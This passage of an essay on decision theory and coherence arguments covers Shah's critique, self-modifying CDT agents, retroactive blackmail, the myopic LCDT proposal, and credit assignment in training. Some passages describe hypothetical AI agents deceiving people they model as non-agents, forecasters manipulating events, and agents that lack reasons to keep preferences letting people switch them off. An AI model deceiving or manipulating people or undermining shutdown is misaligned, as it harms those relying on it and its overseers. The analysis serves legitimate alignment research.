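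Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. If Eve can bind herself, she has more options and so faces a different problem. Good advice in that problem doesn't excuse bad advice in the original one. Meacham also describes *committal decision theory*, which avoids the disaster without requiring willpower, foresight or an earlier commitment. Under this theory, an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs and values.

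Meacham acknowledges that committal decision theory has some odd implications. Suppose someone with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy she could bind herself to is to go and not drink. Under the theory she should therefore go, even though she will probably drink once there. A rule that assumes agents will keep to their plans can harm agents who don't.

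Binding helps some theories more than others. In another of Meacham's cases, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) always backs the Red Sox, because that bet leaves it $1 better off whether it has been told it will win or lose, and it should expect to lose $7 over the ten games. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees and should expect to make $7. If the EDT agent can bind itself before it hears the predictor, it backs the Yankees too.

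A CDT agent benefits less from binding itself to a plan, because in Newcomb's problem it has a reason to commit to taking one box only while it can still affect the prediction. If the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Meacham calls a theory *self-recommending* when, by its own standards, following it is among the best strategies available. CDT and EDT are not always self-recommending, but both are if the agent can bind itself. A CDT agent with this ability can have no reason to change how it chooses and still miss the million, because binding itself doesn't make it take account of the prediction.

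### Losses that never appear among the options

The agent choosing between the egg and the album knows and considers what each trade will bring, but its preferences don't determine which to make. Thornley's rule works here because the outcomes the agent compares include the loss.

The same is true of the halving agent on day 10. Swapping back would leave it with 8, which is worse than the 10 it turned down, so the rule forbids the trade. The rule also stops the trader who offers cash for the claim to 15, because the trader profits only by paying less than 11, which would leave the agent with less than 10. Thornley's rule stops every version of this trick without changing how the agent discounts, whereas the case for full optimization rested on the assumption that such a narrow patch would leave other tricks open.

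But on day 10 the agent prefers 9 that day to 15 the next, so following the rule means acting against its present preference, as McClennen's resolute agent does. Thornley's argument and Petersen's theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that preferences stay the same.

The rule doesn't protect the CDT agent in the Adversarial Offer, where the seller puts money in the boxes she predicts the agent won't buy. The agent turns down buying nothing, which it values at zero, and pays for a box that it expects to bring a profit of at least $0.50. The rule compares options using the agent's own values, and by those values the agent has chosen the better option. The seller profits from an error in those values, and planning on Monday, as policy-CDT does, doesn't correct it.

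An agent that leaves a channel out of its model has even less information to use. Petersen's results for agents with limited awareness show only that the agent couldn't have done better given what it knew, and that an agent with complete preferences would have made the same kind of mistake. Someone who bought a cheap printer without knowing the price of ink never turned down a printer that they knew would be cheaper to run. If they learn the price, they can compare the total costs next time, but that protection comes from the information, and the rule adds little to it.

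In Chicken, a driver could benefit if its opponent knew it would stick to a plan of going straight. But to adopt the plan for this reason, the driver has to realize that its strategy affects what its opponent does. A driver that treats its opponent's behavior as fixed will plan to swerve against one who always goes straight, and sticking to that plan only commits it to losing.

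## Whether an unexploitable agent must pursue goals

Protection based on an agent's preferences covers only what the agent counts as a loss. Others can't exploit an agent, in the theorists' sense, by taking things it doesn't care about, no matter how many such things there are. This is a problem for the case for full optimization.

Rohin Shah, whose objection Grace set out to answer, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that coherence arguments don't exclude any behaviour at all, so they can't show that an intelligent agent must have goals.

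### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose we know an agent's whole policy. For any history *h*, meaning everything that has happened so far, we know which action it would take next. Shah then defines a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step by following its policy. No other action would score more, so it maximizes this function whatever its policy is.

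A reader who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that it needs a small fix if the agent can stop. For example, a robot whose policy is to twitch at every step except the third, when it switches itself off, scores 3. If it kept twitching instead of switching off, it would lose the point for the third step but gain one at each later step, reaching 4 by the fifth. The fix is to award no points after the first departure from the policy.

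Bales uses the same freedom to explain away a money pump. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It seems to have circular preferences, like Alex with the three computers, but its tastes may instead depend on the time. A banana might be worth 2 pennies to it after the first trade, a carrot 2 after the second and an apple 2 after the third, with no other fruit worth anything at those times. Making all three trades then brings it 6 − 3 = 3 pennies, while keeping the apple throughout brings it 2. Grace gives a more familiar example, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back where they started but has no complaint.

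Schwarz also holds that any behaviour fits the philosophers' version of expected utility theory. He thinks the theory should allow this, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is still relevant here. It concerns preferences over outcomes, and we can choose what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is an entire history of the world, only one ever happens, and we never see the agent face the same pair of options twice. Its preferences over histories could still be circular, and we might find that out if we could ask it about every pair, but we couldn't find it out by watching what the agent does.

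Shah regards the theorem as a way to describe preferences concisely. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairwise choices. If these are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes describes them all. Adding lotteries makes the number of choices infinite, but ten numbers are still enough to describe them if the agent obeys the axioms, and the theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

### Agents with nothing to lose

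Shah gives three examples of agents that maximize some utility function but don't seem to pursue goals. One is a robot that constantly twitches. Another always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. The third follows a policy made by picking a random action for each possible history. Shah sees no particular way to exploit any of them.

A trader could label a button "Accept" and take everything the agent in the second example holds. The agent had no use for its possessions, so by its own standards it would lose nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accordingly applies coherence arguments only to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

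A robot that merely twitches might behave identically for a while to one that is trying to twitch as much as possible. But only the second has a reason to avoid breaking down, so it would pay for spare parts, and a seller could overcharge it.

Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitcher, but objects that many arguments had treated this as a consequence of the mathematics, when it is a fact about the people who build AI systems.

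### Two purchasing programs

Most partial agents are less strange than these, but the same reasoning applies to them. For example, a workshop might order parts through a purchasing program. One supplier charges 10 per order, and another charges 40 to deliver the same part an hour sooner.

Suppose the program's utility depends only on how soon the parts arrive, and the owner pays every bill. The program always picks the expensive supplier. It can compare any two options, its preferences never go in a circle, and it satisfies the other axioms. The supplier collects an extra 30 from the workshop on each order, but the program gives price no weight, so it loses nothing it values and would have no reason to change if we showed it the bills.

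A second program tries to fill as many orders as it can over the year, and chooses the faster delivery when it predicts that both suppliers would let it fill equally many. It has a budget of 400. Its world model doesn't link what it pays today to what it can buy later, so it picks the expensive supplier too. It runs out of money after 10 orders when it could have filled 40, which is a loss by its own standards. Once it learns of the link, it will change suppliers without having to change its values.

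The second program hasn't broken any axiom either, because it chose the best option given its beliefs. It needed information that an exploiter's prices could provide, but it would have learned the same thing from any purchase that emptied its account.

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer, by contrast, has a flaw in how it calculates. More information wouldn't fix that, and being exploited does give the buyer a reason to change how it chooses.

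Becoming coherent is therefore different from becoming a full optimizer. Both purchasing programs are coherent, because they satisfy the four axioms, but they ignore what they spend. An agent can also consider every channel and still be incoherent. For example, the directors whose votes on moving their office formed a cycle might have traced every effect of each move before they voted.

Shah's construction makes it hard to tell from behaviour which kind of agent we have. The halving agent that paid 2 to end up with its original claim might simply enjoy swapping claims. Grace proposes looking inside the agent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We would expect the second couple to drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, conflicting preferences can lead an agent to change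 even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

### Limiting what counts as an outcome

One response to Shah is that nobody had such strange utility functions in mind. Yudkowsky's examples involve fruit and money, and how the agent got the fruit doesn't matter in them. If we require an agent's utility to depend only on the state of the world at each moment, coherence does rule out some behaviour.

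Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined this restriction in 2019 using the example of an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent's preferences are circular if it cares only about where it is, but an agent that cares about whole journeys may simply like round trips.

But the restriction also excludes ordinary goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. You couldn't tell from any single moment whether they had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

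The restriction is also too weak. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking the world is in a new state. To find a contradiction, we have to ignore such details and count only the features that people consider important. An agent that is indifferent to everything can also do anything without contradicting itself. And we would have to limit what the agent may believe, because with strange enough beliefs almost any choice makes sense, a point Bales also makes.

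A reader of Ngo's essay suggested a less arbitrary way to group histories, which is to treat two of them as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents in our world would distinguish between them. Nobody designing or training a robot is likely to care whether it twitches in one random pattern or another, so both patterns count as the same outcome and no utility function can favour one over the other. This rules out Shah's construction for the twitching robot.

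Yudkowsky's own reply to Shah also relies on the process that shapes the agent. An AI system could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it trades in circles. But almost any training that grades later results will penalize strategies that go in circles, and Yudkowsky thinks natural selection does the same to animals. Another commenter answered that this argument combines two claims: that training will produce agents that care about results, and that agents that care about results will choose consistently. Only the second is a coherence argument, and Shah had never disputed it.

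Training or selection, then, justifies this restriction, and neither requires an exploiter. Such training penalizes a program that wastes money in circles whether or not anyone collects the money. It also misses whatever the trainers don't measure. If they grade the purchasing program only on how soon the parts arrive, they may get a very consistent program that ignores price.

### Jokers in a stock market

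Whether an agent can be exploited depends largely on whether it cares about resources. In the discussion of Shah's essay, one commenter imagined a class of teenagers playing a stock-market game with pretend money. They don't care about finishing rich and only want the prices to show funny numbers, such as 67 or 666. Anyone who did care about money could easily profit from their trades, but the teenagers wouldn't mind the losses.

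Another commenter replied that the jokers would soon run out of money, and that the traders who took it would then set the prices. This doesn't matter to a joker who only wants one price to be 67 at noon today, since she can spend everything she has and be satisfied. But if she wants it to be 67 every day, she has to keep enough money to move the price, and each trader who profits from her today makes that harder tomorrow. She then has a reason to close the gap that traders exploit, even though she doesn't value money in itself.

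This restriction is well justified, because most goals take resources and resources are limited. A critic of Shah observed that even an *E. coli* bacterium has to use resources efficiently as it swims in search of food. Shah agreed that coherence theorems imply something about agents if we specify which resources are scarce and assume that the agents care about them only as a means to other things. Shah objected to arguments that left these assumptions out.

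Exploitation arguments are strongest when an agent's resources are limited, since resources are what an exploiter usually takes. An agent with lasting goals and a limited budget has a reason to attend to any channel through which it loses money. The first purchasing program has no such reason, because its owner pays its bills and it can't run short. The argument applies to a channel only when ignoring that channel uses up something the agent needs.

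### Keeping the goal simple

Shah's constructed utility function is as complicated as the behaviour it describes. Shah accepts that allowing only simple utility functions would make a difference. If an agent explicitly stores and maximizes its utility function, the function has to be relatively simple, and Shah expects such an agent to pursue goals most of the time.

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximizer. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole universe, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and select the twitches the robot actually makes. The second program would be much longer and predict no better. The choice of programming language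 changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

Fernandez also offers a looser test, on which a system seems goal-directed to someone if treating it as having goals is their best way to predict it. In principle we could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but we usually do better by asking what we would play if we wanted to win. Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best this way, yet they have no reason to worry that their laptops will take over the world. This objection counts against the looser test but not much against the stricter one, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers.

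Another commenter argued that to find out whether a proposed AI system passes the test, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with the behaviour of many possible utility maximizers. By then we could probably answer directly whatever we wanted to know about the system, such as whether it would deceive us.

We can expect simplicity because memory and computing power are limited. After 300 yes-or-no observations, an agent could have had any of about 10⁹⁰ histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate random action for each, so Shah's third agent couldn't exist for long. The twitching robot could, since a random number generator wired to a motor is easy to build. This reasoning doesn't depend on exploitation, because a machine's memory is limited whether or not anyone tries to exploit it.

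Simplicity doesn't clearly favour full optimization either. A utility function that counts only delivery time is shorter than one that also weighs price, and a model with fewer links is shorter than one with more. But if a system already models a channel and values what comes through it, its designers may have to add a special instruction to make it ignore the channel, as engineers do with a stop-gradient. Hubinger's suggestion that full agency might be simpler is most plausible in this case.

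### Health points

In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo writes that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximizer. Ngo thinks this is the real gap, and that a better argument for coherence wouldn't fill it. If we infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, Shah's construction applies. If the preferences are supposed to be something inside the agent, we need an account of what they are, and Ngo doesn't find one in Grace's essay.

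Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points. Another commenter replied that if such arguments showed doctors how to assign health points to patients, that would greatly help them decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. Ngo thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utility functions to reason about how to design advanced AI.

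Bales similarly concludes that a utility model becomes informative only after we limit which utilities and beliefs an AI system might have, which requires already knowing something about the system. We might get that knowledge by studying current training methods or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals, neither of which has anything to do with exploitation. But once we know that much about a system's goals, the knowledge may be more informative than the utility model.

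Ngo's objection is serious for claims about all intelligent agents, but it matters less when we can test a particular agent. If we tell both purchasing programs that high prices will use up the budget, the second changes supplier and the first, whose owner still pays the bills, carries on as before. Someone could still invent a utility function over histories on which the second program gets utility from changing supplier after being told about budgets, but only after seeing what it did. As Fernandez says of the function that fits the twitching robot, such an explanation doesn't let us predict anything.

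## What a partial agent would change about itself

The purchasing program whose goal was to fill more orders lacked a fact, and it changed supplier once it had that fact. It is harder for an agent to correct a flaw in its weights or its way of calculating. If it can rewrite itself, it decides whether to do so in the same way it makes every other decision, so a channel that has no influence on its ordinary choices won't influence this one either.

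Some partial agents would still give up resources to rewrite themselves. A causal decision theorist, for example, would replace much of its decision theory. But these agents would use their old decision rules to choose the new ones.

### Installing one's own weights

In the notation for generalized objectives, fₙ(i) is the weight that the agent puts on reward i when making decision n. At that decision, it ranks possible futures by Σ fₙ(i)rᵢ, where rᵢ is the size of reward i. Suppose it can also set the weights for every later decision. If it sets them all to fₙ(i), its later decisions will maximize the same sum. If it sets other weights, it may later choose something that ranks lower by that sum, so it can do no better than to use fₙ(i) throughout.

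The argument assumes that the agent loses nothing in the process of rewriting itself, that the weights don't affect how competently later decisions are made, and that nobody else reacts to the weights themselves. The last assumption fails in the game of Chicken, where a driver might gain by installing a reckless successor and letting the opponent see it.

An absolutely myopic agent counts only reward n, so its total is the same whatever weights it installs. It won't give up any present reward for a repair, even one that would save its successors from large losses. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the same trait in a myopic agent that imitates people. Such an agent would never give someone a simple plan just to make them easier to imitate as they carried it out.

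The agent doesn't care about preserving its myopia either. It would let someone make all its successors patient or stupid in exchange for a cent now.

Even this result depends on how the agent reasons. Like the agent that refrains from pressing the button, it might treat its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's. It may then pay for a repair that benefits only the next decision, because paying suggests that its predecessor paid too.

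The halving agent does care about later rewards. On day 0 it gives every later day a weight of ½, so it would install those weights, and its later selves would then treat all the remaining days alike. With the rewrite, the agent in the day-0 money pump could pay 1 for the claim to 15 and trust its day-10 self to keep it, which is worth 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 on day 0. Without the rewrite, an agent with foresight would keep the original 10, worth 5, so the rewrite is worth up to 1.5 to it from this trade alone. A naive agent would pay nothing for the rewrite, as with the binding contract.

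An agent can also foresee that traders will exploit it but fail to foresee that it will keep putting off the repair. Suppose it gives future effort and savings half the weight of today's, and rewriting itself takes 4 units of effort and then saves 1 unit on each of the next 30 days. Doing it today is worth −4 + 15 = 11. Doing it tomorrow halves the weight of the effort and loses one day's saving, which gives −2 + 14.5 = 12.5. The agent therefore waits, and if it makes the same comparison every day and always trusts itself to do the job the next day, it never does it. An agent that expected to keep delaying would rather do the job today than wait more than four days.

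An agent with hyperbolic discounting that installs its current weights becomes more patient over time, because it keeps measuring every delay from the day of the rewrite. If an agent with f₀(i) = 1/(1 + i) rewrites itself on day 0, it gives day 10 a weight of 1/11 and day 11 a weight of 1/12. On day 10, it therefore values a payoff on day 11 at 11/12, or about 92 per cent, of the same payoff received immediately. Without the rewrite, it would value it at 50 per cent. If it had rewritten itself on day 5 instead, the figure on day 10 would be 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

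If two copies of the agent rewrote themselves on different days, they would therefore disagree permanently. A trader could profit by buying day-11 payoffs from one and selling them to the other, though neither copy would count this as a loss.

The table shows how much of an immediate payoff's value each agent gives, on day 10, to the same payoff a day later.

| Agent | Without a rewrite | After a rewrite on day 0 |
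|---|---|---|
| Absolutely myopic | 0% | Anything, since it doesn't care |
| Keeps 60% of the value per day | 60% | 60% |
| Halves everything that isn't immediate | 50% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic, with k = 1 | 50% | 92% |

The agent that keeps 60 per cent has nothing to repair because its weights are already consistent, and it would install the same impatience in any successor. The halving and hyperbolic agents stop after one rewrite, because their later decisions then share a single set of weights. None of these agents adds a channel that had no weight to begin with. A purchasing program that gives weight only to delivery times would build a successor that does the same.

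### The successor that a causal decision theorist builds

Suppose a CDT agent can replace its code at noon on Monday and expects to face Newcomb's problem later in the week.

If the predictor will study the new code on Tuesday, the agent has the same causal reason to write code that takes one box that it would have for binding itself. But suppose the predictor studied the old code on Sunday and worked out everything the agent would do, including the rewrite. The agent then calculates causally that a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. It therefore wants a successor that takes one box from Tuesday's predictor and both from Sunday's. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor and adds that any agents it builds will keep the same cut-off, which here is Monday noon.

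Soares and Fallenstein call CDT unstable under reflection in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). They illustrate the problem with two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before being copied would become a cooperator, provided that its copy would then cooperate too. If it could rewrite itself only after being copied, it would become a defector. They accept that this is right if the copy stays unchanged. But if both programs can rewrite themselves, both defect, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

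The repair is far broader than the patches causalists have proposed for the Adversarial Offer. A seller who studies the new code can make no money from the successor, because it buys nothing. But a seller who kept a copy of the old code can run it through the rewrite and predict which box the successor will take. The successor treats that prediction as already settled, so it buys a box and loses money on average. How much this matters for a computer program depends on who kept copies of its old code.

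*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and so treats CDT's instability as a reason to reject it. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, reply that it can be rational to want one rule for future problems and another for those already under way. Both sides can agree on what the agent would build.

In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, one reader argued that the agent has no motive to write an exception for old predictions. A good enough predictor who saw the old code on Sunday would foresee the rewrite, so a successor that always took one box would find the million there. Yudkowsky answered that a CDT agent doesn't reason this way. It holds Sunday's prediction fixed when it compares possible successors, so it expects the exception to gain it $1,000. An agent that counted its rewrite as settling Sunday's prediction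 would already have been taking one box.

The reader later traced the disagreement to a gap in CDT, which in its usual form has no rule for how an agent should choose its own replacement. If the agent can specify what its successor does in each situation, Yudkowsky's conclusion follows. If it can only pick from a list of ready-made theories, it may well pick one that always takes one box, because that theory gains $1 million from every predictor that makes its prediction after the replacement and loses $1,000 with each one that made its prediction before.

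Practical limits also weaken the case for the exception. If the effort of writing it costs $10, it pays only when the agent sees more than a 1 per cent chance of meeting a predictor who used the old code. To apply it, the successor would have to know when the prediction was made. Taking both boxes loses $999,000 if a perfect predictor used the new code, and taking one box loses $1,000 if the predictor used the old code. The CDT agent would therefore tell its successor to take one box whenever the chance that the prediction came from the new code was more than one in a thousand, so the exception might seldom apply in Newcomb's problem.

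### Blackmail with an old copy

The exception matters more when the stakes are closer together. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher with a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy trading program at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the program perfectly from its code and will release the virus only when sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not release it if the program were one that would refuse to pay.

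A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained its code would become one that refuses. In the retroactive version, the researcher already has the original code, but the agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher allows for this when making the prediction.

The program now reasons that it cannot influence a decision based on its old code. If there is any chance q that the virus comes, a successor that pays loses $100 million × q on average, and one that refuses loses at least $150 million × q. Even if q is one in a million, the paying successor looks at least $50 better. The program therefore makes sure that it will pay, and the researcher predicts this. The program loses $100 million, even though it understood the whole scheme and was free to become an agent that nobody would have blackmailed.

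An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) makes a different mistake. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is one and the program would refuse. Once the message arrives, refusing would be evidence of a scandal, so an EDT agent pays.

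Before any message arrives, the EDT agent can compare paying with refusing. A program that pays loses $100 million 99.6 per cent of the time and $150 million the rest, or $100.2 million on average. A program that refuses loses only the cost of the scandal, which averages $0.6 million. The agent would therefore rewrite itself to refuse, even if the researcher had already studied its code, because it treats the rewrite as evidence of what the researcher predicted. Once it has read the message, it no longer has this reason to change. *Partial Agency* calls such agents partial because they stop using a channel once they know how things turned out. The CDT agent's self-repair is limited instead by what it can still cause.

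### An agent that sees no point in changing

Some researchers would like an AI system to stay partial. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes preventing deception with an agent that doesn't consider how its actions affect anyone else's decisions. LCDT stands for "lonely CDT". Like a CDT agent, an LCDT agent has a model of what causes what. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its choice to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions. It then replaces each of those decisions with a fixed guess about what the decision will be.

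Such an agent can expect to move a box but not to persuade anyone. It also sees no point in rewriting itself, because a rewrite matters only by changing later decisions. The proposal assumes that an indifferent agent will do nothing, because that takes the least effort.

Ordinary CDT is less stable in the same test problems. In one of them, the agent simulates an idealized human adviser and has to match its answers. If rewriting itself also lets the agent alter the simulation, a CDT agent will alter it, for instance by making the adviser always give the same answer, while an LCDT agent will leave the simulation alone.

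The cut has to come at the first decision. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* considers a variant that lets the agent's influence pass through one other decision before cutting the link. This variant rewrites itself in every test problem that allows it except the simplest imitation task. Moving the cut far enough away turns the agent into an ordinary CDT agent.

An LCDT-style cut would remove the halving agent's reason to repair itself. The agent might still refuse the trader's first swap if its fixed guess is that it will swap back on day 10. But it wouldn't pay 1.5, or any other amount, to change what it does on day 10, because it wouldn't think it could.

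An LCDT agent can have, and keep updating, an accurate model in which its actions affect people. It removes those effects from the model only when it chooses an action. This is the reply to the objection that the agent's picture of the world is false, and that a capable system might discover the error and drop it. On this reading, LCDT limits the routes by which the agent pursues its aims, so the agent would not act on evidence that people respond to what it does.

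LCDT makes an agent much less useful. An LCDT agent can't sensibly ask someone to open a door, because it expects the request to make no difference. If its reward depends on a person approving its answer, it is indifferent between a right answer and a wrong one. It would also have trouble buying things from a person, though not from a machine. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* accepts these limits and proposes using such agents mainly to simulate other systems, including a human adviser like the one in the test problem.

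The protection also depends on labels, because the agent cuts links only to things that its model marks as agents. If it models a person as a collection of cells, with no single part marked as an agent, it can plan to deceive that person, as any other CDT agent can. It might also get what it wants by rearranging someone's surroundings.

### Agents that avoid the trap and agents that never notice it

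*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance, or rewrite themselves, in ways that fill in the gaps. It compares such an agent to a market whose members can sign contracts. Members who only swap goods may miss some joint gains, but contracts let them collect those gains, so the market as a whole acts more like a single utility maximizer.

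Thornley replied with a dilemma. The agent torn between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album holds the egg, and a trader will offer first to swap it for the album and then to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If the agent knows about both offers, a rule against settling for less than it could have had will stop it from keeping the egg, so it avoids the mistake without having to form a preference between the egg and the album. If it doesn't know about the second offer, it may keep the egg and miss the dollar, but it won't know that it has missed anything. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that you didn't know would win.

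Wentworth objected that real agents fall between the two, since they can plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answered that such an agent can assign probabilities to the offers and treat each choice as a lottery. It will never take a lottery when it knows of another it prefers, and a lottery it doesn't know about gives it no reason to change itself.

An agent can also find out about the dollar afterwards, which weakens the second half of the dilemma. But the agent then learns what offers traders make, so it can avoid the mistake next time without changing its preferences.

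The dilemma is much weaker for other partial agents. A halving agent with foresight avoids the trap but still has a reason to rewrite itself. The CDT agent facing the Adversarial Offer knows about the trap and pays anyway.

### A successor that its maker would dislike

An agent with circular preferences has trouble approving of a change that would make them transitive. Bales considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that is training a successor. A successor with transitive preferences can't share all three. If it prefers A to C instead, it will pay to swap C for A, which means paying for something its maker considers worse.

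Bales assumes here that the maker cares about what happens regardless of who causes it. An agent that cared only about its own holdings wouldn't mind what a separate successor bought. The cost is also limited, because the successor might pay once to move from C to A and then stop, while a trader can lead the maker around the circle until the maker runs out of money. The maker could also build a successor that was indifferent between A, B and C. That successor would never pay for a swap, even when its maker would think the swap worth a small payment.

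A deeper difficulty is that the agent has no consistent way to value a repair to its own preferences. Suppose it will always trade an apple for $1 or $1 for an apple, and will do the same at $2. It can then reach almost any combination of apples and dollars through trades it finds acceptable. Depending on which of its comparisons it uses, a repair is worth a great deal or nothing. Such an agent may still reform, as people often do when someone points out a contradiction, but its preferences alone don't require it to.

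### When someone else makes the repair

A designer can avoid these limits by taking into account what the agent ignores. The absolutely myopic agent's owner may care a lot about next year's losses, which the agent ignores, and the agent will resist a repair only if resisting benefits it immediately. The owner of the program that ignores prices can add prices to its goal. In the retroactive blackmail case, a designer who doesn't reason causally could make the program refuse blackmail, and a researcher who foresaw this would not blackmail it.

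Designers have blind spots too. A designer who reasons causally will install the same kind of cut-off that a CDT agent installs in itself, but will date it from when the first version of the program was written. That is usually good enough, because anyone who made a prediction before then would have had to predict the program from its designer. A designer who discounts hyperbolically will install discount weights that date from the day of the design.

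A designer can also prepare an agent for the offers it is likely to meet, which the agent can't do itself if it has no knowledge of future offers. Thornley accepts that this gives *Why Not Subagents?* a sound argument about designers, but shows that the argument needs a further assumption. Suppose an agent that can't see ahead chooses the egg with probability p and the album otherwise. In half the cases, a later offer would turn the album into the egg plus a dollar, so choosing the egg is a mistake. In the other half, a later offer would turn the egg into the album plus a dollar, so choosing the album is a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 whatever p is, so the designer gains nothing by filling the gap in the agent's preferences.

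If the offer on the album comes up 60 per cent of the time, an agent that always chooses the album makes a mistake only 40 per cent of the time. To do better, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid these mistakes without closing its gap.

A designer may not want the repair. *Partial Agency* observes that some AI research aims to remove barriers to full agency, while other research tries to add them, for example by building systems that let people switch them off. Thornley wants to preserve gaps in an AI's preferences so that people can switch it off, but acknowledges that the AI would lack the usual reason to protect those gaps. An agent usually has a reason to protect a preference, because losing it would lead to choices the agent now dislikes. But if someone fills a gap between two options, the agent's later choices between them won't look worse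 to it, whichever option it comes to prefer.

LCDT has a similar weakness. An LCDT agent is indifferent to self-modification, but this only affects its own choices and doesn't constrain a training process that adjusts it from outside. If the agent scores better when its model stops marking people as agents, training may remove the marks, even though the agent would never have seen a reason to.

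## When training and competition reward the ignored channel

Training can change an agent that sees no reason to change, because training keeps whatever raises the agent's score, whether or not the agent knows why the score went up. Natural selection and competition between firms work in much the same way. So even if an agent never reflects on its losses, we might expect selection to favour rivals that use the channel it ignores.

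*Partial Agency* gives a reason to doubt this. Demski argues that selection produces partial agents by default, because anything that spends resources to use a channel often has to share the gain with rivals that spent none.

### Who gets the credit

The argument begins with a neural network that learns to answer a series of questions. Suppose part of the network can make question n + 1 much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to question n. Training adjusts the network after each question, strengthening the parts that helped and weakening the parts that hurt. After question n, it weakens the part that gave the worse answer. After question n + 1, it strengthens the parts that produced the easy answer, which may not have helped make the question easy. Demski compares parts that benefit in this way to parasites. The part that gave the worse answer can survive if it also produces the easy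 answer, but any other part that can produce the easy answer will take a share of the credit.

This is an instance of the *credit assignment problem*, which Demski describes in *The Credit Assignment Problem* as turning feedback into improvements in strategy. If an agent takes the critical action at step 12 and gets the reward at step 32, the learning process has to connect the two. In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland began building systems out of many small rules that paid each other for useful work. In an early version, a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it. But a rule could accumulate money by activating useful rules without contributing anything itself. Other researchers stopped paying individual rules and instead scored complete sets of rules on their overall performance.

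The difference between these two approaches can determine whether an agent learns to use a channel. Suppose an act brings a loss of 0.1 at step n and a gain of 1 at step n + 1. The table compares a candidate that performs the act with a rival that doesn't.

| What the process compares | Payer's score | Rival's score | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates at step n alone | −0.1 | 0 | The rival |
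| Totals over both steps, in one shared environment | 0.9 | 1 | The rival |
| Totals over both steps, in separate environments | 0.9 | 0 | The payer |

The middle row shows that a longer scored period may not be enough. If one of ten forecasters gives up 0.1 to make the next question easier for everyone, all ten gain 1 and that forecaster ends up with 0.9. All ten are better off than if nobody had acted, but the one that acted comes last. So a forecaster that manipulates events will outscore an honest one only if the manipulation helps its own forecasts more than its rivals', which might happen if nobody else knows about it.

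Natural selection also rewards relative success. A gene whose carriers leave two offspring while everyone else leaves one spreads as fast as a gene whose carriers leave four while everyone else leaves two. As Demski points out, a gene can therefore spread by reducing the reproduction of others, which in extreme cases can drive a population to extinction.

A manipulative hypothesis can start out dominant and still lose. Shah suggested that partial agency arises because learning algorithms treat their data points as unrelated. Demski replied that it would also arise in an idealized learner that doesn't assume this and weighs every hypothesis a computer could run. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis has 99 per cent of the weight, and a rival with the other 1 per cent benefits from the manipulation without losing any score to it. If manipulating lowers the first hypothesis's logarithmic score by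 0.1 per question, its weight falls by about 10 per cent relative to its rival's each time, and the two are level after 46 questions. Eventually the manipulator has too little influence on the answers to manipulate anything, and the gains from manipulation stop.

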